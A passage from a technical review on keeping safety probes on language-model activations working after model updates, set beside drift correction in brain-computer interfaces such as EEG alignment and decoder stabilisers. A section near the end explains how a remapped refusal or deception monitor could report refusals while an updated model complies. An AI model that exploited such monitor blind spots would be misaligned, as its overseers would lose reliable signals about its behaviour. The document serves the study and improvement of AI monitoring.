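| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
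| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

When the old probe was applied to a successor model, its AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from other sources, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. With only 450 XSTest prompts, the true AUC may still have fallen by a few hundredths in some of the eight cases.

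Comparing an old probe's performance on the successor with its performance on the base model understates what is lost by not retraining. A new probe did better than the old one on every successor, by 0.006 to 0.033. Harmful and harmless prompts were easier to separate in the successors than in the base models, which made up for most of what the old probes lost. An operator who doesn't retrain therefore keeps roughly the old performance but misses the improvement a new probe would bring.

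These results look much better than most of Duan's but are close to Duan's figures for refusal probes, which had a similar task. Other updates can damage such probes. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two chat models to refuse harmful requests, standard probes trained on XSTest held up less well than the global anchored ones. Their fine-tuning targeted the distinction the probes rely on, whereas DeepSeek's distillation trained the models to reason.

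Tsatsos also tried models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, which is too small a change to test whether a probe still works after activations change.

### Why a 35-degree rotation costs so little

Suppose the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round, bell-shaped clouds with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are d′σ apart. A probe whose direction lies along the line through the centres separates the mean scores by d′ standard deviations. If the probe's direction is at an angle θ to that line, the gap between the mean scores shrinks to d′σ cos θ, but the spread of the scores is still σ because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The probe therefore keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation.

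To convert the separation into AUC, take the difference between the scores of a random unsafe prompt and a random safe one. It has a mean of d′σ and a standard deviation of √2σ, so it is positive with probability

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled Llama model, the new probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° should leave 82% of this, or 1.71, which gives an AUC of 0.886. A cosine falls slowly at first, and AUC changes little when the classes are already far apart, so even this large rotation should cost only 0.044.

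The actual AUC was 0.897, so the old probe did better than the formula predicts. In the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, while the formula predicts 82% to 86%. In the chat models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less. With only four models of each kind, the pattern is suggestive at best.

Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weight vector. That explains why the old probe's score doesn't fall, but it doesn't fully explain how much of a new probe's separation the old probe keeps, because a new probe might use the same movement. Suppose the two classes differ by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.7) in the successor, a rotation of 35°. The old probe uses only the first coordinate and still gets a separation of 1. If both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, a new probe can combine them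 to get √(1 + 0.7²) = 1.22. The old probe then keeps 82% of the new probe's separation, which matches the cosine of 35°.

If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, the new probe reaches a separation of only √(1 + 0.35²) = 1.06, and the old probe keeps 94% of that after the same rotation. A probe keeps more than cos θ when the classes have moved apart in directions that are too noisy to help much. The cosine formula would be exact if one measured the angle after rescaling the activations to make the clouds round. Tsatsos rescaled each coordinate separately, which does not make the clouds round when coordinates are correlated. The new probes may also have fallen short of the best possible separation, since they had only about 400 training prompts for several thousand coordinates, and this would make the old probes' share look larger.

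The angle of rotation is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 for the five rotations above 30°, and by +0.006 and +0.027 for the two of about 17°. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for prompts that start with "How", by similar amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family.

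### A simulation in which classifiers collapsed

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They report that a drift of about 1° lowers a safety classifier's performance to chance, and they want developers to retrain such classifiers after every model update.

One study trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last-token activations of two small Qwen models, with every activation vector scaled to length 1. The classifier's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. The researchers then added random noise to each test vector, rather than updating the models, and scaled the result back to length 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each coordinate lowered the AUC to about 0.5.

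This noise turns a vector of length 1 by about 31°. The noise has a size of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, and because it is random, it is nearly at right angles to the original vector. Noise with a total length of 0.02 would turn the vector by only about 1°.

Training a model also moves the vectors of related inputs in related ways, whereas Sahoo and colleagues, in their simulation, moved every vector in its own random direction, which scrambles the relations between inputs. In a preliminary run of Tsatsos's experiment, individual prompts had average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between the base and distilled models, which corresponds to turns of 16° to 38°. The vectors had moved about as far as in the simulation, but the probes still worked.

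Even with noise of 31°, the classifier should do better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues calculate a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 for a typical example, and at that ratio the noise would push only about 5% of such examples across the boundary. They also found that half as much noise lowered the AUC by less than 5%. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, doubling that noise to 31° should leave the AUC above 0.7.

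Sahoo and colleagues' test with a common shift is even harder to explain. Adding the same vector to all activations cannot change their ranking, and scaling them back to length 1 changes it very little. Yet the AUC again fell to about 0.5. Something other than drift probably contributed to the drop, perhaps a mistake in how the classifier processed the altered vectors. The researchers also warn that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

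Their warning about confidence is still sound. A linear classifier's confidence depends only on how far an example lies from the boundary, so it can stay high when the classifications are wrong. In the simulation, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while accuracy dropped to 52%. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily miss the failure.

### What the reused probes detect

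A probe that still works after a model change may not be worth reusing. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with a classifier that saw only short sequences of characters from the prompt. Tsatsos also applied the probes and the text classifier trained on XSTest to OR-Bench, which has 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The last two columns show how many of these the probes flagged at their default threshold.

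| Detector | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B probe | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B probe | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

On XSTest, all the probes were clearly better than the text classifier, so they detected more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the Llama probe was barely better. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, so they react mainly to prompts that sound dangerous. Some of the false flags could be labelling errors, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation procedure, but the false flags are too frequent for a monitor that blocks requests.

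Reuse also made false flags more common. On the distilled models, the same probes at the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the benign OR-Bench prompts, although their AUC had hardly changed. Choosing a threshold on XSTest did not help. One that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the probes scored the toxic prompts lower.

### Carrying a probe to a model of a different size

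Tsatsos could copy the probes directly because each successor has the same architecture as its base. A larger model usually has longer activation vectors, so the old weights don't fit. But if a linear map can predict the small model's activations from the large model's, the probe can read the prediction instead. Let Mh + c be the prediction for an activation h of the large model. The old probe's score is then

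w·(Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is again a linear probe, with weights Mᵀw and a new bias, and it works directly on the large model.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned such maps from unlabelled internet text. They ran the same text through both models and trained two maps together, one in each direction. Training minimised the error in the predicted activations and penalised any difference between an original activation and the result of passing it through both maps. On eight classification tasks, probes transferred this way from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M were on average about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M.

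Both models are tiny, belong to the same family and split text into the same tokens. Chen and colleagues also didn't train the maps on chat-formatted text, which most monitors have to read.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested maps between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral passages and used them to carry probes for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUC. For example, if a model's own probe reached an AUC of 0.97, a carried-over probe would reach 0.88 to 0.93.

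These probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation, measured by d′, less than the 88% to 98% that Tsatsos's probes kept in distilled models without any map. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in neutral text but only 13% to 47% in the truthfulness and sentiment texts, so better maps might close some of the gap. Fitting them on text that resembles the monitor's input would probably help and still wouldn't require labels.

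A rough map between models may be accurate enough to transfer one direction but not a whole activation. *VERS* (2026) describes maps from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to larger ones with up to 235 billion. A direction for steering the model's reasoning worked at every size tested. But when a system described activations in words and rebuilt them from the description, its reconstructions explained 33% to 39% of the variance on the larger models, compared with 63% on the small one.

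Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* when a probe can transfer exactly from one model to another. If two models represent the same set of concepts linearly, each activation can be described by its scores on those concepts alone. These scores form a shared space, and a probe for any of the concepts has exactly one counterpart in the other model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two real models share the concept a monitor needs, or that a map fitted on ordinary text will recover the shared space.

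Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes describe an activation by its angles to the activations of example prompts, so they need no learned map. One such probe, trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the correct answers to MMLU questions, had an AUC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on the larger model reached 0.960. Developing a probe on the small model would save a lot of computation.

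Transfer in the opposite direction failed, but the small model's own probe reached only 0.682, so there was little signal to transfer. The failure on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is more troubling. Every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed close to chance, even though a probe trained on that model worked well. The unlabelled anchor prompts did not reveal this failure, so an operator needs at least some labelled examples from the new model to check a transferred probe.

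## Mapping new signals into old coordinates

Krauledat and colleagues built decoders from old sessions and fed them the new session's signals unchanged. In realignment, researchers first transform the new signals into the old signals' coordinates, so that an old decoder will work on them. The hard part is finding the transformation without labels, since a user who has to supply labels might as well calibrate a new decoder.

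### Re-centring each session by its average covariance

For EEG, the simplest realignment needs only the average covariance matrix of a session. He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, call their version Euclidean alignment. Let Xᵢ be the recording of trial i, with one row per electrode and one column per time point. For each person or session they compute

R = (1/n) Σᵢ XᵢXᵢᵀ

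and replace every trial with

X̃ᵢ = R^(−1/2) Xᵢ

After this step, the average covariance is the identity matrix, which means that on average every electrode has a power of 1 and no two electrodes are correlated. The old recordings go through the same procedure before the decoder is trained, so all sessions have the same centre.

Suppose a BCI has two electrodes, one over each motor area. In the first session, the left and right electrodes record powers of 4 and 1 when the user imagines moving the left hand, and 1 and 4 for the right hand. With equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand trials and uncorrelated signals, the average power is 2.5 at each electrode. A decoder that subtracts the right electrode's log power from the left's gives a score of 1.39 for the left hand and −1.39 for the right. The table shows three ways a second session might differ.

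| Second session | Left hand, unaligned | Right hand, unaligned | Left hand, aligned | Right hand, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right electrode's signal doubles | 0 | −2.77 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| The left electrode also picks up half of the right one's signal | 1.45 | −0.69 | 1.18 | −1.18 |
| Nothing changes, but 80% of trials are left-hand | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.63 | −2.14 |

Alignment completely corrects the doubled signal. When the left electrode picks up a mixture, alignment restores the balance between the tasks, but the scores are closer together than before because the aligned signals are still rotated by 14 degrees. The formula cannot remove such a rotation because it relies on the average covariance, and rotating the signals does not change that average once it is the identity.

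In the last case, alignment makes a good decoder worse. The average covariance depends on how often the user performs each task, so the formula corrects for extra left-hand trials as if the electrodes had changed. Calibration sessions usually have equal numbers of trials for each task, but someone steering a wheelchair doesn't turn left and right equally often.

Riemannian alignment, an older method, uses a different average. It measures the distance between two covariance matrices P and Q as

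δ(P, Q) = √(Σᵣ log² λᵣ)

where the λᵣ are the eigenvalues of P⁻¹Q. With a single electrode, this is the logarithm of the ratio between two powers, so 1 is as far from 4 as 4 is from 16. The Riemannian mean is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. For powers of 1 and 16 it is 4, while the ordinary mean is 8.5, so one trial with a huge artefact distorts it less. *Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) presents both means as standard choices for removing differences between days.

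He and Wu tested a version of Riemannian alignment that takes its average from rest periods. It transforms the covariance matrices instead of the EEG signals, so it requires a decoder that works on them. Euclidean alignment produces ordinary signals that any decoder can use, and the whole procedure ran about 4 to 20 times faster than the Riemannian one.

### How much re-centring helps with a new person

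He and Wu tested both methods on two public data sets in which people imagined one of two movements, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They trained each decoder on everyone except one person and tested it on that person.

| Decoder | Seven people: unaligned | Aligned | Nine people: unaligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP with a linear classifier (Euclidean) | 59.7% | 79.8% | 67.8% | 73.5% |
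| Nearest Riemannian mean (Riemannian) | 54.4% | 68.1% | 57.2% | 70.9% |

With Euclidean alignment, accuracy rose for 14 of the 16 people. For the other two, it fell from 77.1% to 72.9% and from 75.0% to 73.6%. He and Wu suggest that alignment can leave each task's signals in different places in different people, or even make the two tasks harder to separate. A few bad trials could also have distorted the average.

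These figures apply when the software already has all of the new person's trials, unlabeled. In a second test, He and Wu simulated a live session in which the software had only 4 to 40 labeled trials from the new person. Alignment again helped 14 of the 16. In *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Wu (2025) reports that experiments in 13 kinds of BCI have since confirmed that the method works.

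Gains were smaller in more recent tests with harder tasks. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, re-centred recordings from three groups of people, using the same eight electrode positions or close neighbours. In one group, a decoder based on the nearest Riemannian mean improved from 31.8% to 45.3% accuracy on four imagined movements, where guessing gives 25%. In their own group of 19 people, who wore dry electrodes and imagined five movements, the same decoder gained only 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

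Notaro and colleagues also examined what re-centring changes. Before it, a classifier could tell from a single trial which of the 19 people it came from with 95.9% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy was 5.4%, almost exactly what guessing would give. But the distances between one person's imagined movements did not change at all. This follows from a property of the Riemannian distance:

δ(EPEᵀ, EQEᵀ) = δ(P, Q)

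for any invertible matrix E. Re-centring multiplies all of a person's covariance matrices by the same E = R^(−1/2) on both sides, so it moves the whole set of movements without changing its shape.

Re-centring cannot make two people's brain activity agree if the activity for the feet resembles that for the tongue in one person and that for the hands in the other. The distances between the activity patterns for different movements had an average correlation of 0.18 between two people. Comparing each person with the average of the others gave 0.42, but that average is less noisy, so the difference between the two correlations does not measure how much people really differ. Training a neural network to make people's patterns more similar did not improve agreement on new people.

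### Removing the directions in which other people's sessions change

Re-centring requires data from the new session. Samek and colleagues instead used other people's recordings to find out beforehand which directions are likely to change. For each person, they subtracted the test session's covariance matrix from the training session's. Power changed most along the eigenvectors of this difference that had the largest absolute eigenvalues. The researchers pooled these eigenvectors from everyone and used principal component analysis to find the few directions that most people had in common.

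They put these directions into the columns of a matrix P and added 10⁵·PPᵀ to the denominator of the CSP ratio. The penalty is so large that the new user's filters can barely use those directions. The method therefore resembles invariant CSP, but it uses other people's sessions instead of a separate recording of the disturbance.

Samek and colleagues argue that this is safer than using other people's task-related filters. If someone has an unusual brain, pulling their filters towards the average could discard most of the useful signal. Removing a few directions out of several dozen rarely does much harm, even if they are the wrong ones.

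The approach works best when the same known change affects everyone, such as a visual cue that appears only in the test session. It doesn't help when the cap slips differently each time. Researchers have to choose the number of directions to remove by testing on other people, because cross-validation on calibration data has the same limitation as in invariant CSP.

### A surface that keeps its shape

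Implanted electrodes lose some neurons and pick up others within days or even hours, according to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*. But during a movement, the activity of hundreds of neurons in the motor cortex rises and falls together in a small number of patterns. In a plot with one axis per neuron, this activity would lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, which neuroscientists call a neural manifold. When the recorded neurons change, the manifold moves within the plot but may keep its shape, much as Natraj and colleagues found with electrode grids on the brain's surface.

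The stabiliser of Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, relies on this. It begins with factor analysis, which describes the recording x at each moment as

x = Ez + noise

where z is a short list of factors and E contains one row of weights per electrode. Factor analysis chooses the axes of z somewhat arbitrarily. The first factor might stand for left and right on one day and for a diagonal on the next. If E₁ and E₂ are the weights from the old and the new day, the stabiliser looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

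‖E₁ − E₂Q‖²

This is called a Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. The old decoder then takes Qᵀz as input instead of z. This method doesn't require labels, and the animal doesn't have to repeat the same movements. However, the rows of E₁ and E₂ are comparable only if some of the electrodes still record the same signals.

Degenhart and colleagues tested the stabiliser on non-human primates that controlled a cursor while the recordings were severely and abruptly disturbed. The animals regained good control under different kinds of disturbance and across multiple days. In some cases, the stabiliser did better than recalibration with labels. It also worked when the brain activity contained little of the information about cursor direction that ordinary recalibration learns from.

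Canonical correlation analysis aligns two days by the time course of the activity instead of by the electrodes. It finds a direction in each day's data so that the signals along the two directions rise and fall together as closely as possible, then finds further pairs. This works even if every neuron has changed, and Bashford and colleagues used it to compare recordings up to three years apart. But it requires trials with the same start, end and number of time points. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out that everyday movements seldom have this clear structure.

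This method depends on the time course of neural activity. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* compared monkeys that reached from a central point to surrounding targets. Axes fitted only to each neuron's average activity per trial matched the animals' activity over time much less well than axes fitted to the full time course.

A third approach learns how neural activity changes from moment to moment. NoMAD, the system in *Stabilizing brain-computer interfaces through alignment of latent dynamics* (2025), represents these dynamics with a recurrent neural network. On later days, it adjusts only the mapping from the recorded neurons to the network, so that the new data fit the old dynamics and the decoder keeps receiving the same kind of input. On recordings from monkeys' motor cortex, decoding stayed accurate for weeks to months without new labels.

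All these methods assume that the mapping is fixed within a session. Lee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Stiefel Manifold Dynamical Systems for Tracking Representational Drift*, let it rotate a little from trial to trial. In a basic version of their model, the factors follow the same rule throughout, and only the weights depend on the trial k:

zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + noise and xₜ = Cₖzₜ + noise

The columns of Cₖ always have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and Cₖ changes smoothly over the trials. The model described recordings from several species better than a model with fixed weights did, and it used fewer factors. It showed gradual drift over minutes, which was slower in the dimensions most important for behaviour. This slower drift helps decoders, since they depend mainly on those dimensions, but a better description of the data does not guarantee better control of a cursor.

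Researchers can also train a network to produce features that drift less. Guo, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference*, compared sessions of speech recordings taken from the surface of the brain over 208 days. The average similarity between sessions was 0.39 for the network's low-level features and 0.80 for its high-level ones. Their system also decoded later sessions more accurately than the existing decoders they compared it with. This is stronger evidence than similarity alone, because a network that ignored its input would also produce perfectly stable features.

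### Five years of recordings from one man

Most of these methods come from animal experiments that lasted weeks or months. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses 73 sessions spanning five years from a participant known as T5. Two 96-electrode arrays in his motor cortex recorded activity while he tried to move his hand as if using a joystick, and a linear decoder turned that activity into cursor movements.

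They first measured how quickly the decoder went out of date. After one to two weeks, changes in the neurons' average firing rates pushed the cursor in a constant direction with 79% of the strength of T5's greatest effort, enough to make control almost impossible. Subtracting the new averages corrects this, but the best decoder weights had also rotated by 71 degrees, which subtraction cannot correct.

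The 71-degree figure overstates the drift, because two decoders from the same session differed by 41 degrees. If that difference is random noise in fitting the weights, the real rotation after one to two weeks was about 64 degrees.

Wilson and colleagues then compared several ways to update an old decoder without labels, including a Procrustes stabiliser like that of Degenhart and colleagues, an alignment neural network, and their own method, PRI-T. PRI-T retrains the decoder instead of aligning the signals. It uses a hidden Markov model to infer from the cursor's path which target the user was probably aiming for, then trains the decoder with those guesses as labels, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

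On pairs of sessions, all three methods reached 89% to 91% of the score of a decoder retrained with real labels. Correcting only the averages reached 78%. These figures exclude pairs on which correcting the averages did not reach a minimum level of performance. Every method failed as the rotation between two sessions approached 90 degrees.

An obvious remedy is to update the decoder daily, while each change is still small. The researchers tested this in a simulation of 60 days of cursor control, with drift matched to T5's. The table shows the average time to reach a target on the last day.

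| Method | One update, straight from the first day | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights with adjusted cursor speed | 9.6 s | – |
| Procrustes stabiliser | 8.6 s | about 3 s |
| PRI-T | 7.9 s | 1.5 s |
| Retraining with labels | – | 1.5 s |

Daily updates helped the stabiliser a lot, but it still took about twice as long as retraining with labels, and in some simulated sessions the cursor was uncontrollable. Each daily map adds a small error, and later maps cannot remove it. If each map is off by 10 degrees in a random direction, the decoder is off by about 66 degrees after 60 maps. When Wilson and colleagues started from a large accumulated error, giving the stabiliser more data only kept the error from growing.

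PRI-T reduced the same error to far below its starting value because it uses information from outside the signals. When the cursor goes astray, the user sees this and steers it back, so the target can still be inferred from the cursor's path even when the decoder is poor. The user can't make these corrections when the method runs on old recordings, which probably explains why it did no better than the other methods on pairs of sessions.

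T5 then used PRI-T for one month without retraining on labelled data. It did better than the stabiliser and a fixed decoder with corrected averages, especially when his brain activity had changed most. On several days, the stabiliser was no better than the fixed decoder. With the fixed decoder, T5 took 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 but only 3.6 on day 28, so his brain activity had partly returned to its earlier pattern. The simulated drift, which only accumulated, may therefore have made long-term use look harder than it is.

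The live test involved one man over one month. Daily updates also depend on daily use, whereas *A brain machine interface framework for exploring proactive control of smart environments* expects breaks of days or even weeks in ordinary life. For speech BCIs, inferring the user's intention is more complicated than finding a target on a screen. Khajehnejad and colleagues still list the need for recalibration among the main barriers to using speech BCIs.

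### Fitting a map from the same prompts

Finding the map is much easier for a language model, because a developer can run the same prompt through the old and new models. Duan used this to repair the probes that fine-tuning had damaged. Each unlabelled prompt, taken from outside the probe's own data, gave a pair of activations at the same layer, h from the old model and h′ from the new one. Duan fitted a matrix A so that Ah′ approximated h, then gave Ah′ to the old probe. Each combination of model, update and layer had its own map, which served all the probes at that layer.

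The principle is easiest to see with two coordinates. Suppose one prompt has the activation (1, 0) in the old model and (0.8, 0.6) in the new one, and another has (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The model has rotated its activations by about 37 degrees, and only one matrix fits both pairs:

A = [0.8, 0.6; −0.6, 0.8]

A third prompt has the activation (1, 2) in the new model. An old probe with weights (1, −1) would give it a score of −1. The map turns the activation into (2, 1), and the score becomes 1, the same as in the old model.

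Two pairs are enough here because A has only two columns. With 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen2.5-7B, an unrestricted fit needs at least 3,584 different prompts. With fewer prompts, the developer has to restrict the map, for example by penalising large entries or allowing only rotations.

Duan tested the repair on 216 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample, 54 for each kind of probe. In 105 of them, the frozen probe had not degraded enough to need repair. The map repaired the probe in all of the other 111.

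| Probe | Repaired, out of 54 | Change in AUC before repair | AUC in the old model | AUC after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | −0.13 to −0.15 | 0.855 | 0.853 to 0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | mainly after safety training | 0.951 | 0.954 to 0.958 |
| High stakes | 24 | −0.013 to −0.045 | – | – |
| Refusal | 9 | −0.001 to −0.010 | – | – |

The perfect count of 111 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or if its AUC after repair was above 0.70, and most of the damaged probes had never fallen below 0.70. The AUCs after repair are better evidence. For privacy and harmfulness, they are practically equal to the original AUCs, though slightly optimistic because Duan reports the best result among the label-free repairs.

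Two controls show that the repair depends on using the correct map. When Duan replaced A with a random rotation, or fitted it after shuffling the pairs so that each new activation was matched with an old one from a different prompt, the probes did much worse than without any repair. It would also be useful to test re-centring the new activations by their average and covariance, as He and Wu did with EEG, to see whether a developer needs pairs at all. Re-centring would probably fail where fine-tuning has rotated the activations, since one cannot identify such a rotation from the covariance alone.

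If A comes from an ordinary least-squares fit, the repaired probe is exactly the one you would get by running the prompts through the old model, recording the old probe's scores and fitting a linear regression that predicts those scores from the new activations. The repair therefore uses a kind of label, but the old probe supplies it, so nobody has to label the prompts.

Brain researchers have no equivalent of these pairs. Canonical correlation analysis only approximates them by treating repeated movements as the same event. A developer can collect thousands of exact pairs in minutes and hold some out to measure the map's error. A developer who has kept the original model, or its activations for a fixed set of prompts, can also map each new release directly back to the original instead of chaining maps between releases, so errors do not build up as they did in Wilson and colleagues' simulation.

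### When a map gives the wrong answer

A mapped probe is still linear, so it cannot do better than the best new linear probe. If the new model no longer separates the two classes, no map will restore the distinction. Duan's fine-tuned models had lost hardly any information. But in Ravulapalli and Chadha's model trained by reinforcement learning, a refitted probe recovered only about half of the lost performance, and a map would probably have recovered no more.

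A map also preserves the old probe's mistakes. Laubrock's truth probe classified negated statements backwards until the model underwent supervised fine-tuning, and an accurate map to the base model would restore that error. A map would also preserve outdated labels, as for the chemistry laboratory whose questions about toxic compounds are now legitimate.

Probes that read the model's own state pose a more serious problem. The map learns to predict the old model's activations for a prompt. That is harmless if the probe detects something about the prompt, such as personal information. But suppose a probe detects that a model is about to refuse, and fine-tuning then removes its refusals. The old model's activations indicate a refusal when a prompt asks for help building a weapon, so a map fitted on pairs of old and new activations for such prompts learns to reproduce that reading. The probe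 would then report a refusal while the new model complies.

Duan's benchmark could not have revealed this, because even the labels for its refusal probes describe the prompt. A deception monitor faces the same risk if an update makes the model deceptive in situations where the old one was honest. Fitting the map only on neutral prompts, where both models behave alike, might reduce the problem. A developer would still need labelled examples of the new model's behaviour before relying on the repaired monitor.

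A long conversation can change what a probe's scores mean without changing the model, so there is no second model to map back to. A developer could instead record the activations for each question with and without the preceding conversation, and fit a map from the first set to the second. For Lampinen and colleagues' truth probe, the map would have to reverse the scores for questions about chakras and leave those for questions about physics unchanged. A single linear map can do that only if the model represents truth about the two topics along different directions. Every new conversation might also need its own map.

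## Re-setting the threshold when all scores shift

If an update adds the same amount to every score, a developer only has to correct the bias or, equivalently, the threshold. That is one number, compared with nearly 13 million entries in a linear map between two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. BCI researchers found early on that correcting this number can recover much of a decoder's lost performance.

### What a new bias recovers in a BCI

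*Towards adaptive classification for BCI* (Shenoy, Krauledat and colleagues, 2006) compared five people's calibration recordings with three feedback sessions that each person completed afterwards. The screen always showed which target to hit, so the researchers knew the correct label for every moment of feedback. They used these labels to calculate how far the old decoder's boundary had to move to work best, and how much more refitting the weights would help.

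| Person | Shift needed | Errors left after correcting the bias | Errors left after also refitting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| al | 0.01 to 0.12 | 89% to 100% | 72% to 98% |
| aw | 0.80 to 0.94 | 74% to 79% | 87% to 99% |
| av | 0.56 to 0.83 | 67% to 80% | 94% to 100% |
| ay | 0.06 to 0.09 | 95% to 100% | 71% to 98% |
| aa | 0.26 to 0.60 | 82% to 97% | 97% to 98% |

The shift is in units of the distance between a class average and the old boundary, so a shift of 1 would put the average trial of one class on the boundary. The third column compares the estimated errors with the old decoder's errors, and the last column compares them with the errors after the bias correction.

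For aw and av, whose scores had shifted most, a new bias removed between a fifth and a third of the errors. Refitting the weights usually added little, but in four of the 15 sessions it removed a further 13% to 29%. Three of these four were apparently final sessions, in which the cursor fell steadily towards three targets at the bottom of the screen. In those three, the best boundary had rotated by 36 to 45 degrees, so a change of task may require more than a new bias.

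Scalp maps from one participant suggest that the scores shifted because the idle rhythm of the visual cortex weakened once there was a cursor to watch. The difference in the maps between imagined hand and foot movements stayed much the same. The idle rhythm also weakened in Blankertz and colleagues' tests with different cues.

Shenoy and colleagues also replayed the sessions with decoders that learned from 60 seconds of labelled feedback. A single bias correction from the first minute did about as well as refitting the weights or updating the decoder continuously. Recomputing the spatial filters from so little data did not help. The researchers recommend one correction at the start, then either two or three minutes of recalibration every half hour or a new bias when the signals change. A one-off correction also means the user doesn't have to deal with a decoder that keeps changing. But the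 users in the replayed sessions had been reacting to the original decoder, and three of the researchers were among the participants.

The bias step at the start of each zero-training run applies this advice. In that experiment, two people's zero-training decoders needed the largest shifts, but their decoders trained that day needed only small ones. Krauledat and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, which was given during the new training recordings but not the old calibration recordings. The new data also came from the same day, which could explain some of the difference.

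### Tracking the mean without labels

In ordinary use no target on the screen reveals what the user wants. Vidaurre, Kawanabe and colleagues, in *Toward unsupervised adaptation of LDA for brain-computer interfaces*, proposed a correction that works without labels. LDA, or linear discriminant analysis, is Fisher's discriminant with the boundary midway between the averages of the two classes, μ₁ and μ₂. Its bias is

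b = −w·m, where m = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

If the user performs both tasks equally often, m is simply the average of all trials, and the software can follow it without knowing which trial belongs to which task. Llera, Gómez and Kappen (2012), in *Adaptive Classification on Brain-Computer Interfaces Using Reinforcement Signals*, write the update after each trial x as

m_new = (1 − β)m + βx

where β, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose β is 0.05 and all features suddenly shift. On average, about half of the error remains after 14 trials and a tenth after 45. A larger β corrects the shift faster but also follows random variation between trials. The weights w stay fixed, because updating them requires the difference between μ₁ and μ₂, which the overall average does not reveal.

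Vidaurre and colleagues compared three adaptation procedures on 19 data sets. They then tested one on recordings from 80 healthy users and four people with high spinal cord injuries, and finally in live use. That procedure did significantly better than the best supervised method of the time.

A team at the Cybathlon championship used continuous adaptation in a race in which people with tetraplegia steer by EEG. The team's 2016 pilot had averaged about 120 seconds in training but took 196 in the qualifying run, which the team attributed partly to shifted features. For its next pilot, the team used software that kept re-normalising the features without labels, as Hehenberger, Kobler and colleagues (2021) describe in *Long-Term Mutual Training for the CYBATHLON BCI Race With a Tetraplegic Pilot*.

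The race suits this method because the track has equal lengths of four kinds of section, each requiring a different mental task. The time spent on each kind is only roughly equal, because a wrong command slows the vehicle, so the pilot spends longer on sections where the decoder makes more errors.

### When one command becomes more frequent

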